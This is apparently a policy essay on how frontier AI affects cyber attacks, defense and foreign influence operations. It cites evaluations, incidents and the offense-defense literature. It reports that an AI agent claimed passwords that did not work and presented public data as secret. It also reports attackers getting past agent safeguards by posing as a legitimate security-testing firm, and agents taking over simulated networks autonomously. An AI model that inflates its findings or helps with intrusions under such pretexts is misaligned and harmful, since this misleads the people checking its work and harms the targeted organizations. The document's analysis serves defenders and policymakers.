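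The finding was soon out of date. Four weeks after RAND published it, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had solved all the same challenges running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It took under an hour for each challenge and cost less than $20 in total. The human participants had had eight hours. The researchers' instructions to Claude Code contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a program froze.

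The models were newer, and an agent had also replaced the chatbot. A person using a chatbot has to describe the problem, understand the reply, try it, report the error and decide what to ask next. A novice can go wrong or give up at any of these points. An agent runs the commands itself, reads the results and tries something else.

RAND's comparison can't separate the two causes, but AISI's measurements help estimate the effect of the newer model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, from late 2024 to February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. The trial used models from August 2025 at the latest, and Opus 4.6 came out six months later. On that trend, the newer model could handle tasks about 2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4 times as long. This is a big improvement, but probably not enough on its own to turn almost universal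 failure into complete success. Removing the novice probably explains much of the remaining difference. The virology test supports this, since novices with a model scored far below the model alone.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what nonexperts could not in 2025, and that unskilled people will be able to break into many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". The second study included no novices, so they infer this from how little the researchers themselves had to do. More importantly, neither study included active defenders, who could have noticed and stopped the attack, or measured how much AI would help defenders. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need realistic systems and people defending them.

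Some evidence from real crime supports the inference about novices. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), researchers at the security firm OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server that one attacker had used. The attacker often typed vague requests, left the agent to work out the rest, and easily got past most of the agent's safeguards. In CSET's terms this is observed use, but one success doesn't show how many similar attackers fail.

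### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says it detected the group in mid-September 2025 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, banned the accounts and warned the affected organizations.

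Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from scouting to attack and which data to take. They got Claude to help by presenting the attacks as a legitimate security firm's tests of defenses.

The percentage doesn't show how important the human's part was. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. The person's share of the time was between 1 and 14 percent, but it included the decision to attack. Claude also claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results.

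Many security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objects that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations check whether the same attackers have hit them. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint, and Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the operation looked more like advanced automation under human direction than true autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated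 them.

The missing traces are the most serious objection, because without them outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's account. The low success rate, which Murray also raises, is weaker evidence against it. A spy agency might be pleased with a handful of intrusions from thirty attempts, especially if they took so little of its staff's time.

The same day, RAND published *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), which said that nobody knew exactly what AI-run cyber operations would be able to do, or when, but that governments should prepare anyway.

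*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such campaigns are still exceptional and that AI mostly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper. It expects mid-level groups to gain most, since they know enough to spot a model's mistakes but used to lack the staff for large operations. It considers the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more representative than Anthropic's case, because one skilled person directed every stage of the breach, using Claude Code and ChatGPT. This account fit attackers who had to correct their tools, but it becomes less convincing as agents learn to correct themselves, as happened in RAND's second study.

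### Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026, the International AI Safety Report still held that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without humans, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, the model produced working exploits 72.4 percent of the time. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, under a program called Project Glasswing.

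AISI's independent report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, says that Mythos solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level CTFs. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

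A later version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts, though ten attempts are too few to distinguish reliably between three successes and six. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so Anthropic was not far ahead of OpenAI.

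Neither range had active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Senator Warner's statement

In June, Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command.

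The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) traces the claim to a single remark by Warner at a Senate hearing on June 11. The Economist reported the remark three days later in an article about export controls on the model, and other outlets repeated it from there. Virtual Uncle, a personal website, gives a longer version of the quotation, in which Warner argues that voluntary testing by AI companies is not enough. Some online posts wrongly described the remark as confirmation by the NSA.

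The remark is secondhand, and no agency has publicly confirmed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. Still, Warner is well placed to hear such things, and Rudd would have little obvious reason to exaggerate his own agencies' weakness. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* describes the break-in as part of a controlled exercise. "Almost all" might refer to every classified system or only to those in the exercise. It also matters greatly whether the model started inside the networks, as in AISI's ranges, and whether anyone was trying to stop it. Without those details, the remark can't show how Mythos would do against a defended system.

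### Was Mythos a break from the trend?

A week before Warner spoke, Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that Mythos should not have surprised anyone. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), he cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best models would score 87 percent on a well-known programming test by early 2026. Mythos scored slightly higher, at 93 percent. He adds that AI systems had been finding unknown software flaws since 2024, when one found a flaw in a common database program. In 2025 a Berkeley team found 15 with the help of models, and Google's system found about 20.

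*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls Mythos "another leap". Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 vulnerabilities by February 2026, and Mythos found thousands two months later.

Benchmark scores and vulnerability counts are both flawed evidence. Capping a score at 100 percent makes large gains near the top look small. For example, the forecast implied that the best model would fail 13 percent of the programming tasks, and Mythos failed 7 percent, about half as many. Vulnerability counts depend on how much money and computing time somebody spends looking for vulnerabilities.

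AISI's measurements suit the question better because AISI gives every model the same computing budget. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. AISI couldn't tell by how much, because Mythos solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time. It also couldn't tell whether the results marked a new trend or a single jump. Meserole is right that the direction was predictable, but the speed was not. His organization's members include Anthropic and OpenAI, though his argument hardly flatters their products, and he used it to urge officials to pay more attention.

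### Astra and a hardened network

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Part of the evidence was a test of writing exploits for known flaws, on which Astra scored 100 percent. Astra may have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws. It again did much better than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

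Irregular, an outside security firm that worked with OpenAI, got a more mixed result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with every reasonable protection in place. OpenAI's definition of Critical also refers to "hardened" targets. The two assessments are compatible only if a browser or operating system can be hardened enough to meet OpenAI's definition but not enough to fall in Irregular's hardest category.

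AISI then built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

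AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's setup gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. One important Windows protection was also off. The network had automatic security software, but no person or AI responded to alarms. But it may still have been more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He does not take the test as evidence that they could get past a capable security team.

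Irregular's results support his caution. GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol in almost every kind of task, but on evasion tests it scored 52 percent against Sol's 51.

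## Does frontier AI favor cyber attackers or defenders?

A model's score on hacking tests doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, because defenders can use frontier models too. Google, for example, used one to find the flaw in hospitals' software.

### The offense-defense balance

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, proposed the theory of the offense-defense balance in 1978 to assess how likely conflict is. When attacking is easier than defending, a government gains more by striking first and has more reason to fear that its rival will. A common rule of thumb for land warfare is that an invader needs three soldiers for every defender. Scholars have argued for decades about whether cyberspace favors the attacker, as many people believe.

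In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), CSET senior fellow Andrew Lohn asked whether AI would shift the balance toward attackers or defenders. He collected nine arguments from the literature for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, then considered how AI might strengthen or weaken each one. He did not judge whether the arguments were right, and he calls his results preliminary.

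The answers depend on how good AI becomes, so Lohn used four levels. At the "status quo" of early 2025, AI speeds up people's work but makes too many mistakes to work unsupervised. At the second level, it handles common tasks reliably without supervision. At the third, expert level, it matches the best people at rare, creative work, such as finding new vulnerabilities. At the fourth, it outperforms every human and is constrained only by hard limits, such as the capacity of a network cable.

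Lohn expected AI to progress unevenly, perhaps becoming expert at finding flaws while still writing unreliable code. Something like this may have happened. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that Mythos is nearly as good as the best humans at finding and exploiting flaws.

Whether AI favors attackers or defenders also depends on who has it. A few organizations might control the best models, or sell them to so many customers that they can't police what each one does, or the models might spread until anyone can run them. An expert model that only banks can use protects banks, but the gangs that rob them can use it too once anyone can download it.

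### Three pairs of arguments

"Attackers only need one success" and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" can both be true, because the first is about repeated campaigns and the second is about a single one. In one campaign, an intruder may have to get past a firewall, antivirus software and a monitor that looks for odd behavior, and a mistake at any of these can end the campaign. But the intruder can try again, and one successful campaign is often enough.

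AI lets attackers run more campaigns. A defender who faces ten times as many must cut each one's chance of success to about a tenth, or intrusions will increase. AI can help the defender add barriers and monitor them, and more attempts give the defender more chances to trace the attacker.

Lohn adds a thought experiment in which a strong defender finds and fixes a million weaknesses while a weak attacker finds only a thousand. The attacker still gets in if the defender missed any of that thousand. Suppose the software has 1,001,000 weaknesses, so the defender has fixed 99.9 percent of them. If the attacker's thousand are a random draw from the total, the chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent. But if the defender's stronger AI finds everything the attacker's AI finds, the chance is zero. Which case is closer to reality depends on whether different models tend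 to find the same flaws.

Another pair sets "defenders determine the digital terrain" against "attackers choose who to strike". Defenders decide which programs run on their network, what connects to the internet and who may open which files. Large companies pay experts to make these choices well. Most organizations can't, and one US government guide to securing information systems is almost 500 pages long. If expert AI were cheap and widely available, a small water utility could set up its network as carefully as a big bank, and might even become harder to attack than the bank because it has fewer computers.

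But attackers can move on to anyone who has not done this. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a simulated conflict, an AI agent playing China attacked ports and the companies that connect shippers with their customers. While the American side defended a broad range of targets, the agent switched to logistics software that nobody was defending.

"Attack takes time" and "defense requires reliability" are both about speed. A tailored attack may take months to prepare. Lohn thinks that faster preparation would help an aggressor even if defenders sped up more, because a cyberattack could then be ready in time for an invasion that lasts days. But every slow stage has to get faster, because any that doesn't will delay the whole attack. Some attacks are already quick. David Kennedy, a former NSA hacker, described one in which more than 30 AI agents took 14 minutes to overwhelm a company's defenses, steal its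 data and lock its files, according to enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek summary of a Washington Post article.

Defenders can't always hurry, because their own mistakes can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. Installing a patch has usually taken much longer than writing it, so Lohn expects AI to help more by testing updates than by producing them faster.

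The other twelve arguments are just as mixed:

| Argument | For | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Defense can be resilient | Defenders | AI can spot unacceptable risks, but people may lose the manual controls and skills they need in an emergency |
| Defenders can observe their networks | Defenders | AI can read far more logs and alerts, but attackers may be able to deceive it |
| Defenders can provision local resources | Defenders | Defenders can run bigger models than an intruder can hide on a victim's machine |
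| There are more defenders than attackers | Defenders | Both sides gain agents, but defenders can share discoveries more freely |
| Offense risks escalation | Defenders | Attackers may trust reliable agents with riskier operations, and agents may misjudge how people will react |
| Attackers are illegitimate | Defenders | Little direct change |
| Attackers choose when to strike | Attackers | Attackers are already fast, so defenders may have more room to improve |
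| Attackers choose their goals | Attackers | An agent could pick a goal after breaking in, without contacting its operators |
| Targets are easy to find | Attackers | More attacks would give defenders more chances to find the attackers |
| Defense has more bureaucracy | Attackers | Faster progress helps attackers more, unless officials simplify approvals |
| Defense has systematic vulnerabilities | Attackers | One model may repeat the same flaw in many programs, although developers can tell it to vary its work |
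| Defense has systemic vulnerabilities | Attackers | Systems gain more parts that can fail, but AI can help map which parts others depend on |

### Why Lohn gives no single answer

Some of these effects favor attackers and others favor defenders, and people also mean different things by "advantage." In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a brief for policymakers, Lohn (2025) considers what would happen if AI made all cyber activity much cheaper. Defenders would save more because they spend more, but attackers could use their savings to attack more often. The result might be more stolen data but fewer and shorter breakdowns of important systems, which would be better for a power company and worse for a company that stores medical records.

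Lohn predicts that AI will probably make networks safer if defenders using AI can keep up with the discovery of new flaws and methods of attack. He worries most about flaws that are difficult to patch, such as those in hardware. A year later, Small Wars Journal (2026) argued that flaws were already being found faster than they were being fixed, and that armed forces should prepare to operate with intruders inside their networks.

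Most of Lohn's nine recommendations exploit differences between attackers' and defenders' work. Attackers depend on originality, but defenders mainly need to get thousands of dull tasks right, so he wants AI developers to earn more credit for reliability than for novelty. He also wants governments to fund live patching, which updates a system without switching it off, and software with mathematical proofs of security. Even a superhuman AI could not break such software directly, although it could attack the hardware underneath. Only a few small programs have such proofs so far.

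Designers can also slow intruders down without much burden on themselves. Many websites already lock an account after too many wrong passwords, and a hospital could require a person's approval before any program encrypts patient files. Lohn proposes keeping manual controls in critical systems, disconnecting some machines from the internet and having operators rehearse AI-related emergencies, including deciding when to shut a system down.

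In a later CyberScoop article, Ji and Lohn, both of CSET, asked the US government for a long-term strategy of measuring how exposed systems are, testing them under attack and shortening recovery times. They dismissed blocking individual model releases as a quick fix.

### Layered defense against attackers that adapt

In the May 2025 brief, Lohn called layered defenses ("defense in depth") promising even against large numbers of intelligent attackers. He was more worried in December, a month after Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign. He argued in an op-ed, *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), that adaptive attackers operating at large scale could break down such defenses.

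A simple model shows why adaptation matters. Suppose a network has four barriers, and an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past each. If every failure means starting again from outside, the attacker gets through all four in an average of one in 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 campaigns. The defender could then offset a tenfold increase in attacks by adding a fifth barrier of the same quality.

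Now suppose the attacker can stay at the barrier that stopped it, work out what went wrong and try again. It then needs about ten attempts at each of the four barriers, or about 40 in total, and a fifth barrier would add only ten more. Each barrier is as strong as before, but the number of attempts needed now adds up across barriers instead of multiplying.

Layered defenses work only if somebody notices an intruder's failed attempts and removes the intruder. A traditional worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, uses the same method everywhere, even after it fails. An AI agent can change its method after each failure, so ignoring alarms is much more dangerous than it used to be. ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks* reports that in August 2026 the US Air Force's cyber command was still relying on divided networks, layered identity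 checks and round-the-clock monitoring. If this reasoning is right, the first two defenses depend on the monitoring to remain useful.

### Sulmeyer's three constraints

Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon assistant secretary for cyber policy who now works at Georgetown, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) for RAND. The paper starts from the puzzle that governments have long described cyberweapons as strategic, meaning they could have broad and lasting effects on another country, but attackers have almost always used them for narrower, tactical purposes.

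He gives three reasons. First, attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do. A planner may know how to switch off a power station, for example, but not how soon engineers will restart it. Second, secrecy rules may prevent people who know about a flaw from telling those planning an operation. Third, sophisticated large-scale attacks require more experts than attackers can assemble.

Sulmeyer expects AI to ease all three constraints, but mainly the shortage of experts, which he thinks has limited strategic results the most. This is plausible, and it fits Mitre's point that AI could supply hackers without the years that states normally need to train them. But having more hackers does not make it much easier to predict how a foreign power company will respond, and officials still decide who may see what information.

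This account is mostly consistent with Lohn's, though it may sound gloomier. Lohn also thinks attackers will gain at the strategic level, because they will be able to prepare faster, try more often and recover lost access sooner. Lohn adds that making many attempts makes it more certain that at least one will succeed. This partly solves Sulmeyer's problem of prediction, but only for an attacker content to disrupt any of a hundred targets. It is much less useful to a general who needs one particular radar to fail at dawn.

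Lohn and Sulmeyer differ more on what will slow attackers once hackers are plentiful. Lohn expects people to keep control of strategic decisions, which involve competing aims that no amount of intelligence can remove. If so, the shortage may shift from hackers to the officials who approve their work. Lohn also says the outcome depends on whether defenders strengthen their systems, and Sulmeyer probably wouldn't dispute this. On ChinaTalk, he described cyber operations as a race between attackers who know about a flaw and defenders who have to find it, fix it and distribute the fix.

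Strategic attacks include espionage as well as blackouts. Buchanan thinks a state with a model like Mythos would mostly use it to get into networks quietly and stay there. Just Security cites the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months taking the security clearance files of millions of government employees and contractors.

### Staged access

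The developers' main answer is staged access, giving a powerful model to selected defenders first so they can fix flaws before attackers have a similar one. In April 2026 Project Glasswing gave companies such as Google, Cisco and Microsoft access to Mythos for defensive work. Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits, according to War on the Rocks' *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*. Participants run the model on their own code, check the flaws it finds, write patches and send them to customers. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox in a single evaluation with Mythos, work that would have taken elite researchers years, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Scaling Intelligence*.

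Through its trusted-access program, OpenAI gives some abilities only to people and organizations whose defensive work it has checked. CSIS reports in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that the leading developers initially limited their strongest models of spring 2026, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, to trusted companies and US government bodies.

Anthropic expects AI to favor defenders eventually, after a dangerous transition. This is a reasonable expectation because software makers can examine their code before they release it, and once every user has installed a patch, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also expect more danger in the near term and think security could later improve, but only with investment and coordination. Caleb Withers, writing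 for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), was less sure, finding that AI had mostly helped defenders so far but that more autonomous systems could tip the balance toward attackers.

The head start is short. Anthropic itself estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, War on the Rocks reports, or between October 2026 and October 2027. Unauthorized people may also get around the restrictions. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, in Homeland Security News Wire, says that reports of unauthorized people using restricted models helped to turn the White House against the policy in June. It argues for giving the models to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too.

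Everyone outside Glasswing has to wait for access, including many governments. CSIS is particularly concerned about small businesses, local utilities and volunteers who maintain free software. Lohn expects AI to help small organizations most, because the big technology companies already employ skilled security teams, yet Glasswing gives those companies access first. Patches from companies like Microsoft do protect millions of smaller customers, but they won't fix mistakes in how a town has set up its water system.

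Attackers can do a lot with ordinary models. On November 13 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free security-testing tool that connects models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to hacking software. Criminals had used it to steal the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to enikos.gr. Others broke into a cloud backup company and tried to use its connections to enter more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems. ARTEX's developer took it offline in October, after copies had spread.

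### The PHP flaws

The first big public test of the race between finding software flaws and fixing them came in October 2026. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. Security researchers auditing it with OpenAI and Google models found and reported two critical flaws, and the PHP project released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

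But word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into vulnerable decoy servers set up by a researcher, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

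This case supports Anthropic's optimism fairly well. People who wanted the flaws fixed found and reported them, and the worst did not happen in the first five days. But the successful attacks on the decoys show that a working exploit existed, so sites that were slow to update were in danger. Five days is also a short time for an organization that has to test every update before installing it.

Staged access could not have solved this problem. A company can quietly fix a program on its own servers, but millions of website owners have to install a PHP update themselves, so the fix has to be public. Publishing it also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Lohn expects AI to speed up slow tasks such as this kind of reverse engineering. He also foresaw that defenders might withdraw services out of fear alone, roughly as the BBC and Wikimedia did for a time.

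CSIS concludes that access to the models helps defenders only if they can also decide quickly which flaws matter and repair them. AI can already speed up some repairs, but the best results have come from pilots and controlled settings. Until it works as well in everyday use, models that find many more flaws may mostly add to maintainers' backlog of repairs.

### The dispute over cryptography

Encryption, which protects bank transfers, private messages and military communications, is even harder to patch than PHP. Replacing a widely used method means changing a huge number of devices and programs, and new encryption can't protect messages that a spy agency has already copied and stored. Experts believe most of the encryption in use is hard to break, but they haven't proved it, and Lohn warned in 2025 that a sufficiently intelligent AI might break it.

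In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (relayed by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

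On December 5 the companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If another government finds the same weaknesses, a pause in the United States would only delay the people working on replacements.

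The NSA's request makes more sense if the weaknesses are hard for others to find and slow to fix, since publishing them would then help attackers for years. The agency also has mixed motives, because it protects American secrets but also breaks other countries' codes, which secret weaknesses make easier. While the findings are restricted, outside cryptographers can't check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat or work out which systems to replace first.

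## Do frontier models strengthen propaganda and foreign influence?

An influence operation is an organized attempt to shape what people think or do while hiding who is behind it. Governments ran such operations long before language models existed, using paid writers, fake social media accounts and friendly newspapers.

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers from CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They included Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry, who also devised CSET's three stages of evidence. The group expected models to help propagandists in three main ways.

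The first was cheaper content. Suppose a paid writer needs four minutes to write a post and one minute to check a post written by a model. If every draft is usable, the model cuts the labor cost by three quarters. If only one draft in four is usable, the writer spends four minutes checking drafts to get one good post, and the model saves nothing. Micah Musser, another co-author, did a fuller version of this calculation in a separate paper that year. He estimated that a model starts to save money when about 25 percent of its output is usable, and that a very reliable one could cut the cost of content by up to 70 percent.

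Frontier models can also make propaganda more persuasive. They write fluently in languages the propagandist speaks badly, and they can word the same message in many ways, so platforms can't detect the campaign by searching for copied text.

The third was automation, since software could run many accounts at once, give each a personality and a posting schedule, and might argue with people one at a time. RAND researchers had a similar worry about small audiences. According to The Washington Times (2023), they pointed to Base 311, a Chinese information warfare unit that favored joining ordinary online communities, chatting about nonpolitical subjects and slipping in political messages later.

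### What the developers have caught

OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks, including networks of scammers and hackers, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude.

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. An operation in Category One stays within one community on one platform. In Category Four it reaches the mainstream media, in Category Five prominent people repeat or respond to it, and in Category Six it leads to a change of policy or a similar concrete result. The scale measures how far a message travels but not how many people believe it.

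The table gives a selection, from least to most successful. It also draws on OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (both 2026) and, for the last two rows, on news coverage of a report OpenAI published on October 8, 2026.

| Who ran it | What they used the model for | Category | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts probably in China | Comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy | 1 | OpenAI |
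| One marketer in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets that praised a minister or attacked the opposition | 1 | Anthropic |
| A French advertising agency, for unknown clients | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 | Anthropic |
| An Istanbul technology company | A platform with about 1,000 fake accounts, aimed at Malaysian voters | 2 | Anthropic |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals and posts in several languages | 3 | Anthropic |
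| An operator linked to United Arab Emirates officials | About 300 fake influencers, and testimony meant for a UN body | 3 | Anthropic |
| Rybar, a Russian network | Posts for its own channels and for seemingly unrelated accounts | 3 | OpenAI |
| A Russian in the Central African Republic | Scripts and staff contracts for a local radio station | 4 | Anthropic |
| An Iranian operation, probably for hire | Nearly 100 articles by seven invented journalists | 4 | OpenAI |
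| Russians running a fake research center in Latin America | Mostly reports to their superiors | 5 | OpenAI |

The last operation was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category Five. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes its best-known success, in which the Russians posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news outlet covered one of them, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

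AI contributed little to this. The operators generated some fake material, but they used ChatGPT mostly for office paperwork. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the research center published was original work by local employees, who apparently did not know they worked for Russians. The operators also asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Their claims of success are therefore poor evidence, and OpenAI could not corroborate all of them.

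The Category Four operations also relied on older media. The Iranians pitched articles to real outlets, and the Russian operation in the Central African Republic had a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had founded. Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest audiences were reached through state radio and television.

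Google's findings are similar. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI for research, translation and writing, but had not achieved a breakthrough with it. One pro-Russian campaign had apparently cloned the voices of real journalists for fake videos. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) reported that as of September, Google still saw higher productivity but no major leap.

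### Which expectations came true

The 2023 study correctly predicted that models would make propaganda cheaper to produce. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce at least 1,500 invented headlines. The study also expected models to attract propagandists for hire, and several of the operations in the table were commercial. The French agency wrote for opposite political sides, apparently depending on who was paying.

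Operators have been less successful at hiding their work. Because readers take dashes as a sign of AI writing, operators often told the models to avoid them or deleted the dashes afterward. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, this left a garbled sentence. More importantly, a propagandist who plans a campaign in ChatGPT is describing it to an American company. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, which helped get them caught.

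Influence campaigns have rarely used AI to argue with people automatically. Google told the press in September that it had not seen anyone successfully use interactive bots in a live campaign. Anthropic's report describes one serious attempt, by people linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. They had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know Claude was writing the messages. This is consistent with Google's statement, since nobody has shown that the contacts changed their minds.

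These findings cover only operations that use the companies' own models, and the companies often stop them early. Anthropic banned the French agency before its sites could build an audience, which partly explains their low reach. Competent operators can also avoid American models. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign seems to have gone ahead without it. The same user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local machines. Even so, the most-viewed image that OpenAI found from the Takaichi campaign on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views.

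### How persuasive are the models?

The results of controlled experiments are more worrying. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 8,221 Americans to test articles written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Among people who read no article, 24.4 percent agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read articles from real covert campaigns and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's articles on the same themes. When a person improved the instructions or chose the best articles, GPT-3's output could be as persuasive as the originals.

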